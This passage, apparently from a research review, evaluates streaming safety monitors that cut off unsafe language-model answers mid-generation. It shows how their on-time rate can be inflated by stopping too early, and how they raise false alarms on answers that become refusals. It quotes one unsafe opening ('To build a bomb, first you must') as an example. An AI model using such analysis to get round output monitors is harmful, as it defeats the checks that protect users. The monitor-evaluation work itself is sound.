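The on-time figure is easy to inflate because all 813 responses are unsafe and the rule doesn't penalise stopping too soon. A monitor that stopped every answer after two tokens would be on time 100% of the time. Premature stops are also very hard to detect, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses. The last column is a check against this inflation, and the cautious version of StreamGuard shows why the first column is not enough on its own.

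To test directly for premature stops, Fang and colleagues had annotators mark the individual unsafe tokens in 300 responses, chosen because the unsafe part was easy to locate. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the FineHarm monitor both stopped near the beginning far more often than the annotators' marks justified. Fang and colleagues suspect that these monitors react to single keywords. Their own system, which reads signals inside an existing moderation model, followed the annotators' timing more closely. But they compared the overall distribution of stopping points, and two distributions can match even if the individual stops are wrong. The distance between the stop and the start of the unsafe content in each response would be a better measure.

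Whether an early stop is an error depends on the monitor's purpose. Kavumba and colleagues train StreamGuard to predict how harmful the likely continuations are, so it should react to "To build a bomb, first you must" before any instruction appears. By Fang and colleagues' standard, that stop is premature. Under both standards, stopping an answer that begins the same way but turns into a refusal or a history lesson would be a false alarm. A useful test set would include many such answers, and evaluators would report the share that a monitor cuts off next to its on-time rate.
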